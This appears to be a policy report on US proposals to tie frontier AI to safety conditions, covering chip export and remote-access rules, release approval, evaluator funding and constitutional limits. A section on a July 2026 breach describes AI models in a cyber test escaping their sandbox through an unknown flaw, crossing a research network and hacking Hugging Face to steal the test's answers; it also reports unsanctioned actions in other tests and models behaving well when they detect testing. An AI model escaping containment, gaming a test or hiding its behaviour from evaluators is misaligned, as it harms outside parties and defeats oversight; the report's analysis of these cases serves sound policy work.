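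Huizenga's text would not direct the department to require a kill switch or any other feature that hinders a chip's performance, and it would not apply to chips inside the United States. The commerce secretary could waive its requirements after notifying Congress if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and other conditions were met. Even perfect tracking would show only that a chip was still in, say, Malaysia, and not who was renting it or what that customer was training.

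The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with a measure on chip sales to China. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, though the leaders had not yet released the final text. Nvidia and other companies had earlier called chip tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. In the week of 4 December, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

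### Checks by cloud providers

A cloud provider can enforce a safety condition more easily than a chip seller can. A seller can't easily take back a chip after it leaves the factory, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer in seconds. If a law made large rentals depend on a safety audit, the provider would have to see the audit certificate before giving a developer access to the chips, and a developer without one would have to stop or find chips elsewhere.

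If cloud providers have to check their customers' safety practices, someone has to check the providers too, because they lose money when they refuse a customer. The biggest providers, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, also develop AI models, so they would be checking their rivals and themselves. A developer that owned its data centres would not be checked unless the law also covered owners.

In November 2026, the United States began to make suppliers and foreign data centres check their customers, again on the basis of nationality. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires suppliers to get a licence before they send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts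 the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. A Chinese company that rented just under that amount would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, even at peak speed. The threshold should therefore stop it training a frontier-sized model at one site, but it could still run existing models there extensively. Because the limit applies to a single data centre or a group of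 linked ones, a company might also rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for training but fine for answering customers' questions.

The rule gives data centres strong reasons to know their customers. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed in a data centre if the centre later starts renting them to a restricted company (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

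Because the rule regulates exports and transfers abroad, it probably doesn't reach a chip that never leaves the United States. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to expand its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A company challenging the rule could cite that history to support its case. Congress may soon weaken the argument, since the measure on chip sales to China that leaders attached to the defence bill also contains provisions on remote access.

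### Land, permits and public compute

A government can also attach safety conditions to the land lease or permit a developer needs to build a data centre. The agency granting it would check the developer's safety plan, perhaps with CAISI's help, years before anyone trained a model at the site. That is early enough to change the company's behaviour, but the plan might be out of date by the time the chips arrived, so the agency would need to keep a right to inspect the site and end the lease. Refusing federal land would be a mild penalty, because the developer could build on private land, but refusing a permit that every site needs would be much harsher.

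President Biden's January 2025 order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), told agencies to find federal land suitable for AI data centres and lease it to developers (AGORA, *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025). Among other conditions, the leases required developers to obtain enough new clean power (PolicyRisk, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025).

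President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, just over six months after Biden signed it, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Trump's replacement order told the commerce secretary to launch an initiative offering financial support for data centre projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. A government could make any of these depend on safety practices too.

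Public compute, meaning computing power that a government owns or pays for and allots to users, would be the easiest kind to tie to safety practices. The agency that runs the cluster could ask every applicant for a safety plan and reject those with poor plans. But most applicants would be academics and small companies, so refusals would mostly affect the developers least likely to cause a catastrophe. A frontier developer with its own data centres would have little reason to apply, since a public cluster of 5,000 H100s would take more than seven months at peak speed to perform 10^26 operations.

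### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The most drastic proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026), would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States, including sites already partly built. The ban would cover any site that developers use to build or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It would also cover most sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips.

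Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws on three subjects:

- The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they were safe and effective and did not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
- Workers would have to share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent it from displacing jobs.
- New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could reject them.

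One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so only Congress could lift it. No official could do so by deciding that the conditions had been met. Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the other requirements, so the three conditions are closer to a statement of what the sponsors want than to a legal constraint on Congress.

The moratorium is an odd safety condition because a developer could not get permission to build by improving its own practices. Every developer would have to wait for Congress to act. Existing data centres could keep running, which would favour companies that had already built the most. The industry would have a strong reason to support an approval law, but also to spend heavily on getting the moratorium repealed. The bill sets no fine for illegal construction, though the energy secretary could inspect sites and make future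 permits depend on compliance.

The bill would also require the commerce secretary, from the day it became law, to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres or other large-scale AI use to any country without laws "comparable" to the ones that would end the moratorium. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race.

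If applied strictly, the test would probably exclude every country. To pass, a government would need to approve AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, let communities reject data centres and ban subsidies for them. Even the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules in the world, doesn't approve general-purpose models before release. The United States would also fail its own test. Because the ban covers shipments to any person in a country that fails, an American company could not send chips to its own data centre in Ireland.

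The bill doesn't define "comparable", list the countries that qualify, or set a procedure or deadline for deciding. The decision would fall to the commerce secretary only because the secretary must impose the ban. The executive would therefore decide what Congress's demanding safety condition means in practice. A secretary who wanted to sell chips could treat an ordinary product-safety law as comparable, and one who wanted to stop sales could decide that no country qualifies.

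The bill also weakens its incentive by requiring so much at once. If South Korea adopted excellent testing for frontier models but kept subsidising data centres, it would, on a strict reading, get no chips, just like a country that had done nothing. A narrower bill could require only independent tests of frontier models and direct the secretary to publish a yearly list of qualifying countries, with reasons, so that foreign governments would know what they had to do.

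S. 4214 has almost no chance of passing in its present form. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine co-sponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). Daly reported in March that most lawmakers in both parties rejected a moratorium. Democratic Senator John Fetterman said he refused to help hand China the lead in AI.

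### Safety or nationality?

| Measure | What access mainly depends on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | Where the buyer and its parent company are based | In force |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Where the remote customer and its parent are based, and how much compute it gets | In force |
| Chip Security Act | Whether someone can verify that the chip has not been diverted | Attached to the defence bill, not yet law |
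| AI diffusion rule | Where the buyer is based, how many chips it wants and how secure its data centre is | Rescinded, never enforced |
| S. 4214 | Whether Congress, or a foreign government, has passed certain laws | In committee |

None of the five makes access depend on whether a developer has tested its models or has a sound plan for dangerous ones. The diffusion rule depended partly on security practices, and S. 4214 would require a later law on safety approval. The other three depend on who the user is, where the user is, or where the chip is.

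These rules are based on customers' nationality mainly because American officials wrote most of them to keep computing power away from China's armed forces and intelligence services. Nationality is also much easier to check than safety practices. A chip seller can look up a customer's parent company in an afternoon, but it cannot judge whether the customer's tests for biological risks are any good.

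The FRONTIER Act could partly solve that problem. Its licensed verifiers would assess the largest American developers, and Congress could then forbid cloud providers to rent big clusters to any of them without a favourable assessment. The provider would only have to look at the assessment document. Congress would have to pass that rule separately, because the FRONTIER Act puts its duties on developers and verifiers and would let a developer with a poor assessment keep all its chips.

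## Do the reasons for safety conditions outweigh the reasons against?

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that frontier models can do harm. People disagree about whether officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and whether the benefits of trying outweigh the drawbacks.

Supporters of safety conditions start from the fact that a developer keeps the profit from a risky decision, while strangers may bear much of the loss. A breach in July 2026 gave them a concrete example.

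### The Hugging Face breach

To measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI gave a test called ExploitGym to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with the usual safeguards against hacking turned down. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server. They used a previously unknown flaw in that server's software to escape, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. The models guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They broke into its servers using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its database.

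Hugging Face had no say in the test and nothing to gain from it. Its security team stopped the intrusion, and the company had to rebuild the affected machines, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The models also got into four accounts on other companies' services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

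People interpret the breach very differently. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks it followed nearly the same sequence of steps as an attempted AI takeover, and argues for slowing down and for shared safety standards. Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to lead safety work at CAISI, the US government's evaluator. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the models acted of their own volition, and expects the necessary measures to be less sweeping than the alarm suggests. The argument about outsiders holds under either interpretation, because Hugging Face's servers were compromised whatever was going on inside the models.

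But a condition on release would probably not have prevented the breach. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so it would have had no reason to submit it for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol could have been approved and still taken part in the breach. In its later technical report, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but the company was not using them in this test.

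Compulsory testing could even make such accidents more common, since evaluators have to turn safeguards off to find out how well a model can hack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, turned them off for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems because a testing partner had connected them to the internet by mistake.

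Conditions on testing itself would have had a better chance. A law could require an outsider to check that the test environment is isolated before a hacking test, and require the developer to monitor the test live and stop it at the first escape. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting duty might also have alerted officials to the earlier warning signs, if the regulations counted a model's escape from its test environment as a loss of control.

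### Promises and the price of caution

Another argument for legislation is that companies can change their own promises. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework broke promises many people had relied on, and that the company can rewrite the new version at any time. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that Anthropic had given up its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the changes as necessary flexibility.

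Calvin also pointed out that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. A law that enforced only that document would not restrict how Anthropic uses its models internally.

Supporters also argue that a rule for everyone removes the commercial disadvantage of being careful. Amodei described this disadvantage in a reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the company probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by waiting. Its filters against biological weapons also block some legitimate research, and competitors advertise their own looser ones. If every developer had to run equally strict filters,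 customers would gain nothing by switching.

Amodei was defending a company against criticism, and Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced several of the choices on the list. A company can also support a rule in general but propose a weak version of it. In June, Amodei called for government power to block releases, but the bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn would have made that power very hard to use.

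The argument is still good because it doesn't depend on any company's motives. A developer willing to spend three months on extra tests if its rivals did too may reasonably refuse to do so alone. The voluntary pact President Trump made with AI companies in September does not remove that worry. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so each has to guess whether the others are complying.

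### Can anyone measure safety well enough?

The most serious objection is that a law cannot let safe models through and stop dangerous ones unless someone can tell which is which.

Evaluators can measure some kinds of misuse reasonably well. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, which Scale AI developed with the US government's evaluator. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and the best got roughly 67% right. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. An official could use results like these to demand better safeguards before release, although a score on written questions doesn't show how much a model would help someone in a real laboratory.

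Loss of control is much harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for finding out whether a model might try to undermine human control, and warns that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity. One difficulty is that a model may behave well because it has noticed it is being tested. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the model before it.

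A METR review from October 2026 shows what an outside assessment can establish. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also had a lower opinion of its monitoring than they would have formed from the published evidence alone.

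The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed or cut what they wrote, though it made no cuts. Even so, their reasoning should worry a regulator, because they drew reassurance from the model's limited abilities, and that reassurance weakens as models improve.

METR soon had more access to study a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research, and four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community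 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

When measurement is this poor, the result depends on who has to prove what. If a law let developers release a model only after confidently ruling out dangerous misalignment, Anthropic's July models would have failed on METR's assessment, even though the reviewers thought the risk was low. If the government instead had to prove an imminent catastrophe, as in Anthropic's bill, those models would have passed, and very probably so would a considerably more dangerous one. Neither rule would do what its supporters want until the tests improve.

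### Who would evaluate the models, and by when?

The US government's AI evaluator is very small. CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reports. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials say its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worries people who want its findings to be independent.

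J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft of the federal bill would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it. The draft implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year. If five developers each submitted four models a year, that budget would provide $5 million per evaluation, compared with $500,000 under today's budget. Money alone would not be enough, because most people who know how to evaluate these models work at the companies they would be evaluating.

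A staff shortage matters most when a law sets a deadline. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework that would eventually require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

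In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reviews the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan mainly objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, because models would pass by default if the evaluator was overloaded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a framework modelled on aviation safety, under which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

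Suppose CAISI could finish ten evaluations a year and developers submitted 20 models a year. If developers could release a model once the evaluation deadline passed, half the models would reach the public unevaluated. Developers could make this more likely by submitting several at once or answering questions late. If they had to wait until CAISI had finished, the queue would grow by ten models a year. After two years, a new model would wait two years for its turn and be obsolete by then. An administration could also keep a company it disliked off the market by leaving its application unread.

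A time-limited extension is better than either, but it only postpones the choice. If CAISI has 60 days and one 30-day extension, the law still has to settle whether a model that remains unevaluated on day 90 can go on sale. One answer is to release it to a limited group of vetted customers, and to allow any further delay only if a named official gives written reasons that the developer can challenge in court. The 60 days should start only when the developer has handed over everything the evaluators need.

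The default matters less if the evaluator has enough staff, and US drug regulation shows one way to pay for them. Drug makers have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992 to fund faster reviews, and they cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it. Frontier developers could easily afford similar fees, and having to wait for approval would give them a reason to want the evaluator well funded.

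### Start-ups, delay and foreign rivals

The cost of an audit depends only partly on the size of the company. If audits cost $2 million a year, three years of them would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $60 million over that period, and 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $6 billion. Khan compares audits and compulsory evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it tries to join the frontier. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, adds that audits and evaluations could expose developers' trade secrets.

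A legislature could change who pays for compliance, for example through a levy proportional to revenue, instead of exempting small companies from the duty. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would also stop developers from choosing their own evaluators.

Delay can reduce safety as well as cost money, because defenders need good models too. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models while responding to the July attack. It ended up using a Chinese model on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). If a review kept the best American models from security teams for six months, attackers could still use other models in the meantime. Anthropic gave selected partners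 access to Mythos for defensive work in the months before its general release, and a law could allow the same while evaluators finish their review.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing frontier development outweigh the drawbacks. They want any policy to avoid disadvantaging careful companies and countries. A related fear is that developers will move elsewhere to avoid the conditions.

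How likely developers are to move abroad depends on what the law regulates. If Congress required approval to sell a model to Americans, a developer that moved to Singapore would need the same approval as one in San Francisco, so it would gain little by moving. A condition on training gives developers a much stronger reason to leave, because they could train abroad and still sell to Americans. Neither condition does much about a foreign developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. Restricting that developer would take an agreement with its government or control over the chips it uses.

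### Which condition suits which risk?

| Condition | Misuse after release | Theft of weights | Loss of control during internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Good fit, especially for downloadable models, which nobody can recall | Poor fit: thieves can strike before release | Poor fit: the developer may never release the model |
| Continuing duties | Useful for monitoring customers and repairing safeguards | Good fit: security rules can apply as soon as the weights exist | Good fit: rules can cover isolation, monitoring and outside assessment |
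| Emergency suspension | Works while the model runs only on the developer's servers | Too late once someone has a copy | Works only if somebody notices and the power covers unreleased models |
| Conditions on chips or data centres | Poor fit: misusing a finished model takes little compute | Good fit if they require secure data centres | Limited: developers with their own data centres may escape them |

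Requiring approval before release works best against misuse, which is also the risk evaluators can measure best. It works poorly against loss of control, because developers now use some of their strongest models only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the strongest model the company had released by mid-July. An official who reviewed only models intended for release would have missed it.

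METR (2026) judged in its June 2026 progress report that regular assessments of a whole company were much more promising for misalignment than checks on one model at release. It had already tried such an assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily. A legislature could make such assessments compulsory without deciding what counts as a passing score.

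A suspension power would have done less in July than its supporters suggest. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI admitted its role. But Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by the time OpenAI contacted it.

### What better design can answer

Legislatures can largely meet the objections about cost, capacity and delay by writing levies, fees, early access for defenders and a sensible rule for missed deadlines into the law. They can also protect trade secrets by having developers file a complete version with the regulator and publish a redacted one. Khan recommends this because the regulator could then check whether the redactions are justified.

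Khan warns that developers would have fewer duties than they have now if Congress displaced state laws immediately, because federal test methods and qualified assessors take years to develop. Congress could avoid that by keeping the state laws in force until the federal system is running.

Legislatures can partly avoid the measurement problem by regulating precautions instead of results. An inspector can check whether a developer isolates its hacking tests, monitors its internal agents and protects its weights, even if nobody can measure the remaining danger. The July breach is a strong reason for such rules, which would not keep any model off the market. But a company can follow them mechanically. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in protest, as arguing that the industry's problem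 goes deeper than specific rules or laws, to its culture.

There is a good case for requiring approval before release for misuse risks that have a usable test, such as help with chemical weapons, provided that Congress pays for the evaluators. The case is much weaker for loss of control. If METR or someone else concluded next year that a model was capable of causing a catastrophe, but nobody could tell whether it was likely to, legislators would risk either blocking a harmless model or allowing a dangerous one, however well they drafted the law.

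## What legal limits do legislatures face?

Congress could enact nearly every safety condition described so far, including a rule that no frontier model goes on sale without official approval. The Constitution mostly affects how Congress would have to write the rule. The part of today's AI laws most vulnerable to constitutional challenge is one of the mildest, the duty to publish opinions about risk. States face the same limits and some extra ones, because federal law overrides theirs and they may not burden interstate trade too heavily.

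| Limit | Approval before release | Duty to publish safety information |
|---|---|---|
| Power over commerce | Congress has it | Congress has it |
| Free speech | Probably allowed if the tests concern dangerous abilities; less certain for published weights | Facts are fairly safe; forecasts and opinions are at real risk |
| Delegation | Allowed if an official decides under a stated standard | Allowed |
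| Fair procedure | Needs reasons, deadlines and a way to object | Needs clear wording |
| Takings | Rarely requires compensation | May require compensation if it exposes trade secrets |
| Conditions on benefits | Allowed if the condition relates to the benefit | Same, but forced statements of opinion are risky |

### Congress's power over commerce

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. In Gonzales v. Raich (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even home-grown medical cannabis because such local activity, added up across the country, substantially affects an interstate market. Training a frontier model easily passes that test, since the developer buys chips and power in national markets and sells the model everywhere. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $110 million if an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its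 peak speed.

The Court has also held that Congress cannot use this power to punish non-economic conduct, such as carrying a gun near a school, or to make people buy health insurance. Neither limit helps a developer that has already chosen to train a model for sale.

A bill can cover less than Congress has the power to regulate. The US House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer that ran a model only inside its Texas laboratory might argue that the definition doesn't cover it. Congress could remove the doubt by naming internal use, which it could almost certainly regulate under Raich.

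### Can the government hold back a model?

The First Amendment restricts laws that limit speech, but courts have not settled whether a model's weights or outputs count as speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide.

The closest cases to weights concern computer code. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. Weights are further from ordinary speech than that program, since nobody can read them. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them has a better claim to protection than a company that sells access to a chatbot.

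If courts did treat release as speech, the outcome would depend largely on whether the law targeted the content of that speech. Judge Tallman (2026), in *CA Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, applied the strictest standard of review to a California law on compulsory workplace meetings because it covered only meetings about politics or religion. A developer could argue that a release test also targets content if a model fails for explaining how to make a nerve agent. The government would answer that it was testing for a dangerous ability, not judging the model's views.

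The government would have good precedents for defending against a free-speech challenge. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that barred TikTok from operating in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed the law affected speech but found that national security justified it under intermediate scrutiny. In 2010, the Court applied a more demanding test and still let Congress ban expert advice to terrorist groups.

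A release rule would be much harder to defend in court if officials could delay decisions on applications for long periods. A two-year wait for a safety evaluation, for example, would be a constitutional problem. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system because it did not guarantee a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. In 1999 an appeals panel used similar reasoning, by two votes to one, against export licences for encryption code, though the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Courts require fewer safeguards for permits unrelated to content, but Congress would be unwise to rely on a release rule being treated that way.

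### Can the government make a developer publish a safety report?

A law that makes a company publish something also regulates its speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests that courts use:

- Under strict scrutiny, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
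- Under the most lenient test, named after the 1985 case Zauderer, the state may require facts that are uncontroversial and reasonably related to a substantial interest, if the burden is not undue. Most laws survive.

The main AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law (order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and applied the intermediate test. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had produced evidence. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that an appeals panel heard the case on 18 November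 and seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments.

A climate case is the better guide for safety reports because they contain predictions, whereas disclosures about training data are factual. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on two state laws about emissions and climate risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that the state probably could not require them to report emissions by suppliers and customers, or their financial risks from climate change. The court objected to the risk reports because they would make companies predict uncertain events and express value judgments on a politically contested subject.

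A frontier developer's safety report contains both kinds of statement. "We ran 600 chemistry questions and the model answered 400 correctly" is a fact about a product, like a company's figure for its own emissions. "We judge the remaining risk of a mass-casualty attack to be acceptable" is much more like a statement in a climate-risk report. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both call for some judgments of the second kind.

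An older Ninth Circuit ruling also poses a problem for the states. Sokhansanj and Arnold recount that the court blocked a California law requiring online services to report the risks their products posed to children and the steps they took to reduce them. The judges objected that companies would have to give opinions about harmful content. A required report on AI-assisted bioweapons would similarly make companies describe risks and remedies.

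A safety report may do better, because it concerns the company's own product and because preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors. Reporting whether a model can break into a power grid also doesn't require a company to judge what children should read. But under strict scrutiny, the state would still have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

In the climate case, the judges suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead. The same reasoning would favour requiring AI developers to secure and test their models over requiring them to write about the danger. A legislature that chose disclosure because it seemed gentler could therefore find its law harder to defend.

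Better drafting can reduce the danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about the product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A statute could require a list of the tests a developer ran, the results and any departure from its framework, and leave the overall judgment to an official. Sokhansanj and Arnold also suspect that judges distrust disclosures that undercut a company's message. This could be a problem for the FRONTIER Act, under which a very large developer must publish a summary of a verifier's assessment even if the developer disagrees with it.

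The law may soon change again. The climate ruling was a 2–1 decision at an early stage of the case. The dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, would have blocked the emissions reports too. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) says the disagreement could attract a larger panel or the Supreme Court. If Bennett's view prevailed, even a requirement to disclose a bare list of test results might need to pass strict scrutiny.

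### Delegation to an agency or a private verifier

Only Congress can make federal laws, but it can let an agency fill in the details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down a statute under this rule only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

The comment concerns *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a Supreme Court case about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets what telecoms companies pay into the fund, using figures from a private company that administers it. According to SCOTUSblog, a lower court found that Congress had given too much power to the FCC, that the FCC had given too much to the private company, or at least that the combination was unlawful. The challengers then argued the two points separately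 and asked the justices to abandon the intelligible-principle test, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment explains. The Court rejected the whole challenge by six votes to three, holding that the statute gave the FCC enough guidance and that the private company only advised it.

The FRONTIER Act should comfortably satisfy the limits on delegating legislative power. Its standard, that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is loose as a safety rule but probably legally adequate, since the Court has accepted standards as broad as "the public interest". The role of private verifiers should also be permissible because they only report and advise, and an official licenses them.

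A tougher bill could be unconstitutional if it barred a company from releasing a model whenever a private verifier gave a negative opinion, with no appeal. The verifier would be making a binding decision about another company, and in 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for others. Congress could avoid the problem by having an official confirm or reject the verifier's finding within, say, 14 days.

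Congress should also state explicitly that an agency can block a model. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authority before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, and whether GPT-6 can go on sale is probably such a question.

### Fair procedure

The government cannot deprive a company of property or liberty without due process. Under Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the company's interest against the government's, along with the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards. In an emergency, officials can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago do this to seize food the city believed was rotten.

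The emergency orders in the US House of Representatives text follow that pattern. The Secretary of Commerce would normally have to give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before suspending a model, but could skip this if the danger were too close. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the dates would run as follows:

- By 11 March, the developer applies for a hearing.
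- By 10 April, if it applied on the last day, the Secretary decides. The Secretary has to show the developer the evidence and carries the burden of proof.
- On 15 April, after 45 days, the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has made it final.
- A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could get up to ten years in prison.

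The weakest point is the limit on access to a judge. Until the order becomes final, a developer could bring only a constitutional claim to court, so it could not argue simply that the Secretary had misread the test results. Current tests are poor, so the risk of a mistake is high, and 45 days off the market could cost a big developer billions of dollars. Courts would probably still accept the delay because it is short and the danger is extreme. In 1988 the Supreme Court let regulators suspend an indicted bank official for up to 90 days before deciding whether to reinstate him.

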